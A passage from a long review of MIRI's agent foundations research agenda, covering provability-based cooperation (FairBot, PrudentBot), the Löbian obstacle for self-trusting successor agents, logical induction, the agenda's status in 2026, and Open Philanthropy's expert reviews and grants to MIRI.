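There is no matching argument for mutual defection, because FairBot acts only on proofs of cooperation. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different proof systems. This covers one of the cases in MIRI's agenda, a player that runs the same method in another language. The result does not extend to the player that makes the same choice only 98% of the time, because FairBot needs a proof that the other player will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues listed a probabilistic version among their open problems.

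FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 points when it could have 3. Some people would call that decent behaviour, but "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" compares such a program to a cold virus that "cooperates" with its host by not making them sicker, which doesn't oblige the host to spread it in return. The paper's improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. Before cooperating, it also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot has to make this second check in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Proving that FairBot would defect against a defector requires knowing that PA will not prove the false statement that the defector cooperates, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

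Barasz and colleagues acknowledged limits to their result. No program can do best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes it. Games with several good outcomes, or with three or more players, raise bargaining problems that the method does not solve. The researchers also considered whether intelligent, rational agents would now cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "In a word, no, not yet." Real agents seldom exchange source code reliably, and the proof searches might be intractably long.

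As first defined, FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, so it never finishes if there is no proof to find. Barasz and colleagues addressed this briefly, writing that a version that checks only proofs up to some length would still cooperate with itself if the limit were high enough. Andrew Critch supplied the mathematics in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). A version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, according to the reference list of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

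Critch's theorem guarantees cooperation above some limit but does not give a usable value for it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, lists finding one as an open problem. Solving it would require first showing that a specific proof system meets a condition of the theorem, then calculating the limit. With a reasonable formula for the limit, a programmer could work out how much computation two such agents need to cooperate.

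The theory is now well supported. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specified a concrete proof system and checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also determined what happens when a length-limited FairBot meets a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. A few of their outcomes depend on an unanswered question about the length of certain proofs, and the Lean theorems state that dependence explicitly.

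Other researchers have avoided proofs. One approach, which Levine also describes, is to run the opponent's code and respond to what it does. The program has a small chance of acting without running that code, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that parsed their opponents' code, and populations of these models reached approximate equilibria. These methods are closer to practical use, but they don't provide FairBot's guarantee.

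### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate, but it is an obstacle for self-improving agents. An early design for such an agent was Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as able to rewrite any part of its own code once an internal search finds a suitable proof. Ten years later, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simpler version of the problem. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. According to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at a workshop in November 2012.

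Because of the Löbian obstacle, an agent that acts only on proofs in a formal system *T* cannot trust everything its successor proves in *T*. The agent could approve only actions it had already checked itself, which would defeat the purpose of building a faster successor.

The step from "provable" to "true" was harmless for FairBot because FairBot makes the statement true by cooperating when it finds a proof that both programs cooperate. But proving that the reactor in a power station will stay cool does not make it stay cool.

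Researchers have found several ways around the obstacle, but each has a drawback. The simplest is to let every agent trust only agents with weaker systems. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. An agent that reasons in PA+5 can trust what PA+4 proves about goals of the form "this never happens". If PA+4 proved such a goal and it were false, PA+4 could also verify a counterexample and would contradict itself, but PA+5 assumes that PA+4 is consistent. So the agent can approve a successor that reasons in PA+4, which can approve one that reasons in PA+3. After five handovers, the agent in charge reasons in plain PA and cannot approve another agent that does the same. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described an "infinite waterfall", an endless sequence of systems in which the agents never reach the bottom, though each successor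 is still weaker than the agent that built it.

Benja Fallenstein's approach, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system. Roughly, the system contains a symbol *κ* for an unspecified whole number, and an agent trusts what its successor proves about *κ* after replacing *κ* with *κ* − 1. *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, points out that the agent never learns anything about *κ*, so the trust doesn't run out at zero and the agent can always approve another agent like itself. In exchange, the agent's guarantee becomes vaguer, because it can prove that its plan is safe for the next *κ* steps, but the number of steps is unspecified.

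The obstacle extends beyond agents that search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, widely used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent when they include self-referential sentences. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

### Truth with a margin of error

Another option is to give up certainty. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own notion of truth. If it could, one could write a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was false. An agent with this limitation will have trouble believing that everything its successor proves is true, because it cannot express that claim.

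At the November 2012 workshop Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz found that probabilities partly avoid this limit. The paper that followed, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), was the draft that Timothy Gowers had commented on. It adds a symbol *P* to the language, which gives the probability of every sentence, including sentences about *P*. They wanted the system to know its own probabilities, and asked for the following:

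If *a* < *P*(*φ*) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(*φ*) < *b*") = 1.

In other words, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. The system can therefore determine its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. To apply this to the paradox, take a sentence *λ* that means "the probability of *λ* is less than ½". If the probability were less than ½, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of *λ*, which would make the probability 1. If it were more than ½, the system would be certain that *λ* was false, which would make it 0. The probability must therefore be exactly ½. The system is then certain that it lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower range around ½, but cannot tell whether it is below ½.

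A *P* with this property provably exists. The margin of error matters because similar principles about exact certainty fail. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves that even a very weak theory of self-referential probability becomes inconsistent if one adds the rule that whatever is certain is certain to be certain.

The result was an advance on a famous limit, but it did not produce a tiling agent. The proof shows that *P* exists but gives no feasible way to calculate it, and an agent needs more than a notion of truth to judge its successor. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which removed a proof that tiling was impossible but did not show that it was possible.

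In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan at the start, with a response to everything it might observe. Such an agent never prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects how well it does. The proof takes a few lines, but they found the result unsatisfying because no realistic agent could work out every response in advance.

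Another version chooses each response when it is needed, so the agent has to trust choices it has not yet made. This is much closer to Vingean reflection. Demski and colleagues proved, under five assumptions, that this agent does not prefer to modify itself either. One assumption allows each self-modification to change only one response. Another requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose, which they compared to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They called their results mathematical sketches. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated follow-up on a personal website, tries to weaken that requirement by letting the agent initially misjudge how good its choices will be, as long as the average error shrinks to zero as it learns.

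The obstacle therefore remains for an agent that wants full certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI systems, leaves it in place and aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for help, that tiling needed much more work before it would yield non-obvious advice, and that many results remained unpublished.

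### Prices for unproved statements

Research on logical uncertainty began with lists of properties that good probabilities for mathematical statements should have. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's confidence in a general claim, such as "every number has this property", should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more cases. Hutter and colleagues wanted their 2013 proposal, which no computation can approximate, to satisfy this condition.

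Gaifman's condition is too strong, though it looks harmless. A computer can check simple statements such as 2 + 3 = 5, so these get probability 1 if true and 0 if false. The condition then determines the probability of a claim about every number from the individual cases, and the claim gets probability 1 only if every case is true. Repeating this for more complicated statements makes probability agree with truth for every statement of arithmetic. A formula for the probabilities would then be a formula for truth, and Tarski proved that arithmetic has no such formula. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses this argument to rule out every such set of probabilities that arithmetic can define, including many that no computer could calculate.

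Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, gave up Gaifman's condition and began with betting instead. All five authors worked at MIRI. They imagined a stock market with one stock for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a reasoner sets the prices, which are its probabilities, so a price of 50 cents means it considers the statement equally likely to be true or false. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction produces more and more theorems.

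The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares in response to the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its trades is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader's holdings have a value under each way of labelling statements true or false that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits them.

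This relaxes a traditional argument for the laws of probability, that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The traditional version is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem the reasoner hasn't worked out can always win money from it.

Under the criterion, prices come to reflect patterns before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose that each day there are two new statements about a long computation, one that its output is 0 and another that its output is 1. They cannot both be true. If each cost 70 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for a total of $1.40 and never owe more than $1, for a profit of at least 40 cents. Repeating this every day would bring unlimited profits, which the criterion rules out, so the two prices must eventually add up to about $1 or less, even if nobody has finished the computations.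 *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains more generally that traders can profit from any pattern a fast program can identify if the prices do not reflect it.

The prices also come to match frequencies when there is no useful pattern. Distant digits of π look random to anyone who hasn't calculated them. Suppose the market kept charging 15 cents for a share that pays $1 if the *n*th digit of π is a 7. A trader could keep selling these shares, waiting for earlier bets to settle to limit its risk. It would pay out on about one share in ten, so it would gain about 5 cents a share on average. The price must approach 10 cents to prevent this.

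A statement can even be about its own price. If it means "my price today is below 50 cents", its price approaches 50 cents, much as *λ* got probability ½, but this time an algorithm can calculate it. A logical inductor, meaning any reasoner that satisfies the criterion, also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is a form of the self-trust that agents relying on proofs had struggled to achieve.

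To build one, Garrabrant and colleagues started from the fact that for any trader there are prices at which it does not trade. They listed all the efficient traders and combined them into one "supertrader" that includes more of them each day. The algorithm then sets prices at which the supertrader cannot profit, which ensures that none of its members can exploit the market.

"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power because it must simulate a growing number of traders, most of them presumably useless. It has no method for selecting which questions are worth working on. Its guarantees concern the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense, and the market would still satisfy the logical induction criterion.

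"Logical Induction" compares its algorithm with 17 properties that researchers had wanted from such a reasoner, some of them since 1950. The algorithm has 12 of them. It was designed to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten followed, which is good evidence that the criterion captures something important. The algorithm could not meet Gaifman's condition, does not run efficiently, and does not concentrate on questions that matter for a decision. The paper lists the remaining two properties as unclear. One of them is sensible reasoning about things that cannot happen, which the agenda's problems on decision theory need.

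Logical induction is the closest MIRI came to an equivalent of Shannon's ideal chess player, but it has not yet led to solutions to the related problems. Demski and colleagues hoped to use it in a theory of tiling and ran into two difficulties. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent also needs probabilities for complete descriptions of its own beliefs, but these descriptions are much too long for the inductor to have assigned them probabilities yet.

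### The agenda's problems in 2026

The tally below covers the agenda's 14 technical problems. "Solved in theory" means there is a proof but no practical method. Some of the other labels are debatable, particularly where researchers have changed the question.

| Problem | Status | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | Reformulated | Researchers now treat it as part of a broader topic, "embedded agency". There is no accepted equivalent of Solomonoff's predictor. |
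| Ontology identification | Reformulated | Levine asks a related question about what a concept is inside a trained system. |
| A general procedure for finding the best action | Stalled | Updateless decision theory is a candidate, but it has no good version for agents with limited powers of deduction. |
| Logical counterfactuals | Stalled | Proofs settle special cases such as two FairBots. There is no general rule. |
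| Probabilities for a reasoner with limited deduction | Solved in theory | Logical induction does this, impractically. |
| Starting probabilities for logical statements | Partly solved | Logical induction provides a set that a computer can approximate. Gaifman's condition is impossible to meet. |
| The Löbian obstacle | Partly solved | Agents can approve similar successors if they accept weaker systems or vaguer guarantees. |
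| Trust between agents that use probabilities | Partly solved | There is a truth predicate from 2013 and a tiling theorem from 2025 that needs strong assumptions. |
| Three problems on correction and three on value learning | Reformulated | Researchers have restated much of this work for machine learning. |

This record counts against the explanation that MIRI's problems were never tractable, at least if "tractable" means that researchers could make progress on them. Small groups made progress on several of the problems within weeks, and logical induction gave a general answer to a question philosophers had been asking since 1950. How impressive these results were is a separate question, and Open Philanthropy consulted outside experts about it.

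MIRI called these problems tractable, but some were far more workable than others. The successes came where a mature branch of mathematics already fitted the question. Logicians had studied provability for decades before FairBot, and the argument from betting dates from the 1920s and 1930s. Nobody had a comparable tool for describing an agent inside the world it is trying to predict, and progress on that problem has mostly meant finding better ways to state it.

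Workable problems also remain. Levine ends each section of his invitation with at least one problem that a mathematician could start without experience in AI safety. For FairBot, he suggests writing two small agents that search for proofs in a weak system and tabulating the shortest search limit at which they begin to cooperate.

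## How did expert reviewers and funders judge the agenda?

In 2016, while deciding whether to fund MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked experts how much progress the institute had made and how much its agenda would reduce the danger from advanced AI. Their answers are the best direct evidence of what informed outsiders thought. Most were unfavourable, but Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 that year and much larger sums later.

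### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy reviewed five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. All five concerned highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

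Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth item, a result on logical induction, got no external review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Finally, the advisers and the foundation's staff met for a day to compare their impressions.

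The advisers knew the subject well, but they were not neutral. All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as MIRI (2016) pointed out when it announced the grant. Steinhardt and Amodei had also argued against parts of MIRI's strategy in 2013, while Christiano had helped produce some of MIRI's early results and tended to be the most optimistic of the four.

### The verdict on progress

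The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought the total output they had reviewed was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and that a supervised student would get substantially more done. The comparison was unflattering for an institute that had spent $1.65 million in 2015, though the advisers had reviewed only a selection of MIRI's work.

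Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the detail about the expert reviews. "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did best of the three. HOL, or higher-order logic, is a formal language used in software that checks mathematical proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar envisioned a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking that the new version is sound. Their prototype supports reasoning about proof checkers that check proofs about other proof checkers, nested to any chosen depth. Greater depth requires stronger assumptions about the existence of very large infinite sets, and each new version of the program needs one fewer assumption than the last, like the agents that descend from PA+5 to plain PA.

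The external reviewer called Fallenstein and Kumar's work an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Universities could train a few more each year, but mostly used those resources for more fashionable topics. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on any self-updating software and had apparently not built a working proof checker inside the logic. Even so, the problem is a good example of one that was tractable but that few people were qualified to work on. Stating it clearly would not have produced many more researchers without years of training.

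Two other papers deal with logical uncertainty. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gives a way to predict the results of long computations from observed patterns, even when the results may arrive very late.

One external reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" was enthusiastic about the general area but did not find the paper's results particularly interesting. The algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The reviewer strongly suspected that no general method could determine how close a probability was to its final value, and saw no reason to focus on the properties MIRI had chosen. The other reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the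 algorithm did better than earlier ones. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that earlier ideals of this kind could not be computed at all, so he counted even a doubly exponential algorithm as progress.

The reviews of "Asymptotic Convergence" were harsher, though the two reviewers disagreed about how difficult the work was. One thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The other estimated that a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher with the right knowledge would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. This reviewer also found several gaps in MIRI's proof.

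Soares agreed that neither paper was especially compelling on its own. He found it interesting that the simplest methods for respecting logic and for learning from patterns did not fit together. MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction, so the external reviewers had judged two preliminary steps without seeing the result.

Logical induction was received better than the papers reviewed in 2016. When Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017, it cited a very positive review of the result by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The 2016 verdict of limited progress was therefore reasonable for most of the papers reviewed but probably too harsh for the programme as a whole,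 and it is only weak evidence that MIRI's problems were never tractable.

### The verdict on relevance

The advisers generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the danger. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to find. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance "particularly tentative", partly because so few people were clearly qualified to judge. The most capable systems of the next decade were deep neural networks, which made the advisers' worst case for the agenda the most relevant one.

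One adviser thought the HOL paper was probably the most impressive of the MIRI papers they knew, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. They expected AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped, in which case the Löbian obstacle would probably not arise. If it did, they thought an agent could start with enough extra axioms for any finite number of successors. A second adviser also doubted the paper's relevance but considered it about as promising as other safety research, because MIRI had a stronger argument than most if one accepted its assumptions.

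An adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" objected that good reasoning in the long run does not make a system safe. A system could be certain of something it had not proved and still satisfy MIRI's condition, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. A system that never noticed certain patterns could still be perfectly safe if it knew how uncertain to be.

This adviser chose double Q-learning as an example of better research. Q-learning trains a system to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and its estimates tend to be too high. Double Q-learning corrects this bias and improved the performance of systems people were already building. Soares agreed that this was a good kind of research, but thought machine-learning researchers were well placed to do it without MIRI, which preferred uncrowded topics.

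The adviser's preferred example was in machine-learning form, but they do not seem to have objected because the work was unfamiliar. They thought "Inductive Coherence" was significantly better written than the average conference paper they reviewed, and they explained why its guarantee would not help with a system that has to act after a limited time. These reviews therefore support the charge of irrelevance more than the machine-learning version of the thesis. But the reviewers were a few people who already cared about AI safety, and other researchers may have stayed away for different reasons.

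MIRI also made its case hard to judge. The same adviser could not find an explanation of how the result would make AI safer in the paper or in MIRI's blog post about it. Another adviser had to speculate about why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty. Poor explanation may therefore account for some of the scepticism, although Dewey's long conversations with MIRI did not remove it.

Soares traced most of the dispute to two disagreements. He accepted that people would probably not have a deep theoretical understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems. But he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning such systems without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. He meant a change as large as the one from hand-written expert systems to deep learning. No comparable shift towards MIRI's kind of theory followed in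 the next decade. He may still have been right about how hard alignment is, but that alone would not make the agenda useful for the systems people built.

### Did MIRI's prediction make the review uninformative?

MIRI had warned the foundation that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If good and bad work would have received the same reviews, no one could tell from the reviews whether MIRI's work was good.

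Before the reviews began, Soares wrote down rough probabilities for how external reviewers would rate each paper.

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | Actual external reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% | 65% | 25% | One, very favourable |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two, both unenthusiastic |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two, both critical |
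| "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

His figure for "Asymptotic Convergence" shows how little a poor review might mean. Suppose a reader initially gives the paper a 50% chance of being valuable, and that reviewers never praise worthless papers and praise valuable ones of this sort only 8% of the time. After one review without praise, the reader should still give it about a 48% chance.

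But Soares was too pessimistic about the HOL paper. He expected most reviewers not to understand it, and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorems. The one external reviewer understood it, explained why Gödel's theorems did not rule it out, and praised it. A single review is limited evidence, but it suggests that a specialist could recognise good work by MIRI without months of conversation.

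The detailed criticisms are also more informative than the overall ratings, because a gap in a proof counts against a paper whether or not the reviewer understands the purpose of the theorem. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. When a reviewer said that the proof did not establish the result, Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. Soares said that the reviewer had also made a mistake by recommending a standard method that fails on an example in the paper.

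The choice of papers may also have hurt MIRI. Soares had counted the two papers on logical uncertainty as one result and "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", a paper about agents that have to predict one another, as the fifth. The foundation counted the two logical uncertainty papers separately and did not review the "grain of truth" paper. Soares gave at least a 40% chance that external reviewers would like that paper.

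MIRI's warning therefore weakens the verdict on progress, but the review is still informative. The warning weakens the verdict on relevance less, because that verdict came from the advisers and Dewey, who had much more contact with MIRI than the external reviewers did. Soares had also expected scepticism about relevance. For the papers he scored, he gave only about a 15% to 20% chance that the advisers would see important progress on AI risk.

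### Dewey's estimate and Soares's reply

In 2017 Dewey published a fuller assessment of HRAD. He summarised MIRI's case as follows. At some point people may no longer be able to correct an advanced AI system. If its designers have no satisfactory account of how it should reason and make decisions, they will make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic.

Dewey agreed that existing ideals of reasoning were unsatisfactory, for most or all of the reasons MIRI gave. But he doubted that HRAD would supply the missing account in a form that applied to real systems. He estimated a 20% or so chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had done relatively little other alignment research. His estimate fell to about 10% once he allowed for that other research, and he considered this the right figure for deciding what to fund. He expected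 some parts of his assessment to turn out wrong.

Dewey's main reason was that he could not find a case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix its faults. His strongest candidates were Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent that uses such a predictor to choose its actions. Neither seemed to have helped with real systems in this way, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work. Even good axioms might require too much computation, and a practical approximation might lose the properties that made them attractive. He also counted it against HRAD that it had few advocates among AI researchers, who had shown more interest in value learning and corrigibility.

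The estimate fell from 20% to 10% because Dewey was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising, especially Christiano's proposal to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It also would not need a perfect understanding of human values. Christiano argued that even a vague understanding is enough to know that people do not want to be killed, and that a system with roughly the right idea would ask before acting and could then improve.

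Wei Dai, an independent researcher who had worked on decision theory, replied that Christiano's proposal might look better only because far fewer people had examined it. Christiano answered that his proposal was concrete enough to criticise easily, and that MIRI's approach would eventually face many of the same problems. The comparison was uncertain on both sides, so the lower figure of 10% depends heavily on Dewey's confidence in a very young line of research.

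Soares thought Dewey had summarised MIRI's case fairly well, but he corrected the point about small mistakes. He was worried about early choices that look minor but cause severe problems later, and did not expect a typical bug to cause a catastrophe. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security flaws decades later. He thought a careful team was most likely to fail either by never achieving general AI or by seeing that its system was misaligned and not knowing how to fix it.

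He also thought AIXI was a poor precedent because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He preferred Shannon and Pearl, whom MIRI had cited before, along with Turing and Bayes. Bayesian theory had helped people justify practical methods in machine learning, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to do the same. This is a plausible reply to the claim that basic theory never helps, but it doesn't identify a case in which such a theory made an AI system safe, which was closer to what Dewey had asked for.

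### Four arguments for the same research

Dewey and Soares were partly arguing about what HRAD was supposed to achieve. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, found that its defenders had used several arguments, sometimes without making clear which one they meant. They identified four:

- *Incidental utility:* HRAD teaches people something useful about safety, such as how a flawed decision procedure might fail. This is easy to defend because it doesn't claim that HRAD is better than other research. The research could still do harm by speeding up the development of powerful AI, and Dai gave this as a reason for having stopped his own work on decision theory.
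- *Deconfusion:* People cannot align advanced AI while they remain so confused about what agents and good reasoning are. Yudkowsky compared it to trying to reach the Moon without having invented calculus. Critics reply that experiments with machine learning can also reduce confusion. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, adds that an imprecise theory is too many steps away from a working system to be much help.
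- *Precise specification:* An exact theory of rationality would let people build at least one advanced AI that they understood from the ground up. Shah doubts that anyone will find a theory that exact, and Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be messy. Dewey's objection is that even an exact theory might not apply to practical systems.
- *Prediction:* An exact theory would let people predict roughly what *any* agent will do, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands. The same doubts apply, and this is a much more demanding goal than understanding a single well-designed system. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for it, though the independent researcher John Wentworth was working towards it.

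All of these arguments except incidental utility imply that HRAD is the most important kind of AI safety research and that alignment is impossible without it. Anyone who accepts them must also believe that safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed on its own.

The success of deep learning weakens the argument for precise specification most, because a blueprint for a different kind of AI helps only if somebody builds that kind. A theory that could predict any agent would still apply to neural networks, but it is the hardest to find. The argument for deconfusion also survives, but the goal is so general that an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the research had succeeded. A machine-learning researcher in 2017 could reasonably have accepted that the work had incidental benefits and still chosen to work on something else.

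### Why a sceptical funder kept paying

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and took in $1.6 million. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, mainly because of the review. Its staff thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose a figure similar to what they expected to recommend for stronger academic researchers in the field.

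General support for MIRI then rose to about $14.6 million over the four grants from 2016 to 2020.

| Year | Amount | Period | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Uncertainty about the review, MIRI's past contributions, and the value of having more researchers and approaches |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | The favourable review of logical induction, and less worry that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement |
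| 2019 | $2.65 million | Two years | Much the same pros and cons as before, with a committee setting the amount |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | Two years | The same reasoning and the same committee |

The foundation had reasons for its 2016 grant besides the mathematics. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were considering it. It also wanted to compensate senior staff for the considerable time they had spent on the review, and hoped that MIRI's new machine-learning agenda might produce better work. Its strongest argument was that it might have underestimated the research. In that case a grant could do a lot of good, because traditional funders were less likely to support this research than most other safety work.

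Dewey thought a 10% chance of being very helpful was enough to justify some HRAD research, given how few other people would pay for it. He also thought MIRI was already about the right size for that purpose, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth. He thought other alignment research was much better at attracting new people, which he expected to be the main benefit of the foundation's technical grants at the time.

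In 2017 Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It remained sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Much of this change was due to one respected machine-learning researcher, who praised a result that was not in machine-learning form. A strict machine-learning version of the thesis would predict neither the researcher's enthusiasm nor the grant. Still, the episode suggests that approval from somebody in the field carried weight with the funder.

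The later grants are weaker evidence about the agenda. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) attributes the amount to the combined judgements of a committee for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to spend money and time. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020 for its largest grant to MIRI. According to MIRI (2020), that grant and the remainder of the previous one came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. This implies total budgets of about $7.3 million a year, more than four times what MIRI spent in 2015. Open Philanthropy reported no new assessment of the mathematics to explain the increase, and MIRI could spend the money on other work, so the growth in funding is poor evidence that experts had come to think better of the 2014 problems.

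## Who took the work up, and what kept others away?

Grants show that a funder was willing to pay for MIRI's research, but not that outsiders were doing it. The agenda's problems attracted a few dozen young mathematicians and computer scientists, and later some philosophers, logicians and game theorists. Most of the machine-learning researchers who studied the problems closely chose to work on something else.

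### What came of the workshops

MIRI held five research workshops in 2013. According to MIRI's review of that year, 35 researchers took part and seven more people attended only the first day of a workshop. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Only three were assistant professors or above. Almost all the participants were under 30, and few had published much.

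MIRI put an application form online in June 2013 and received 227 serious applications by the end of the year. It considered 60 of the applicants promising, with another 47 still to assess, and 23 of the 60 attended a workshop that year. About half of those 23 had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. In roughly six months MIRI found about a dozen capable newcomers, which is the kind of response the simple tractability thesis predicts. One of the year's recruits, Nate Soares, taught himself the mathematics from MIRI's list of recommended textbooks and co-wrote the agenda a year later.

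Much less independent research followed than Muehlhauser had hoped. MIRI also hired some of the most committed participants, so they were no longer outsiders. In 2017 Wei Dai named eight people besides Christiano who knew the research well from MIRI's online forum and were not working at MIRI when Open Philanthropy made its first grant. Three of them had since joined MIRI's staff.

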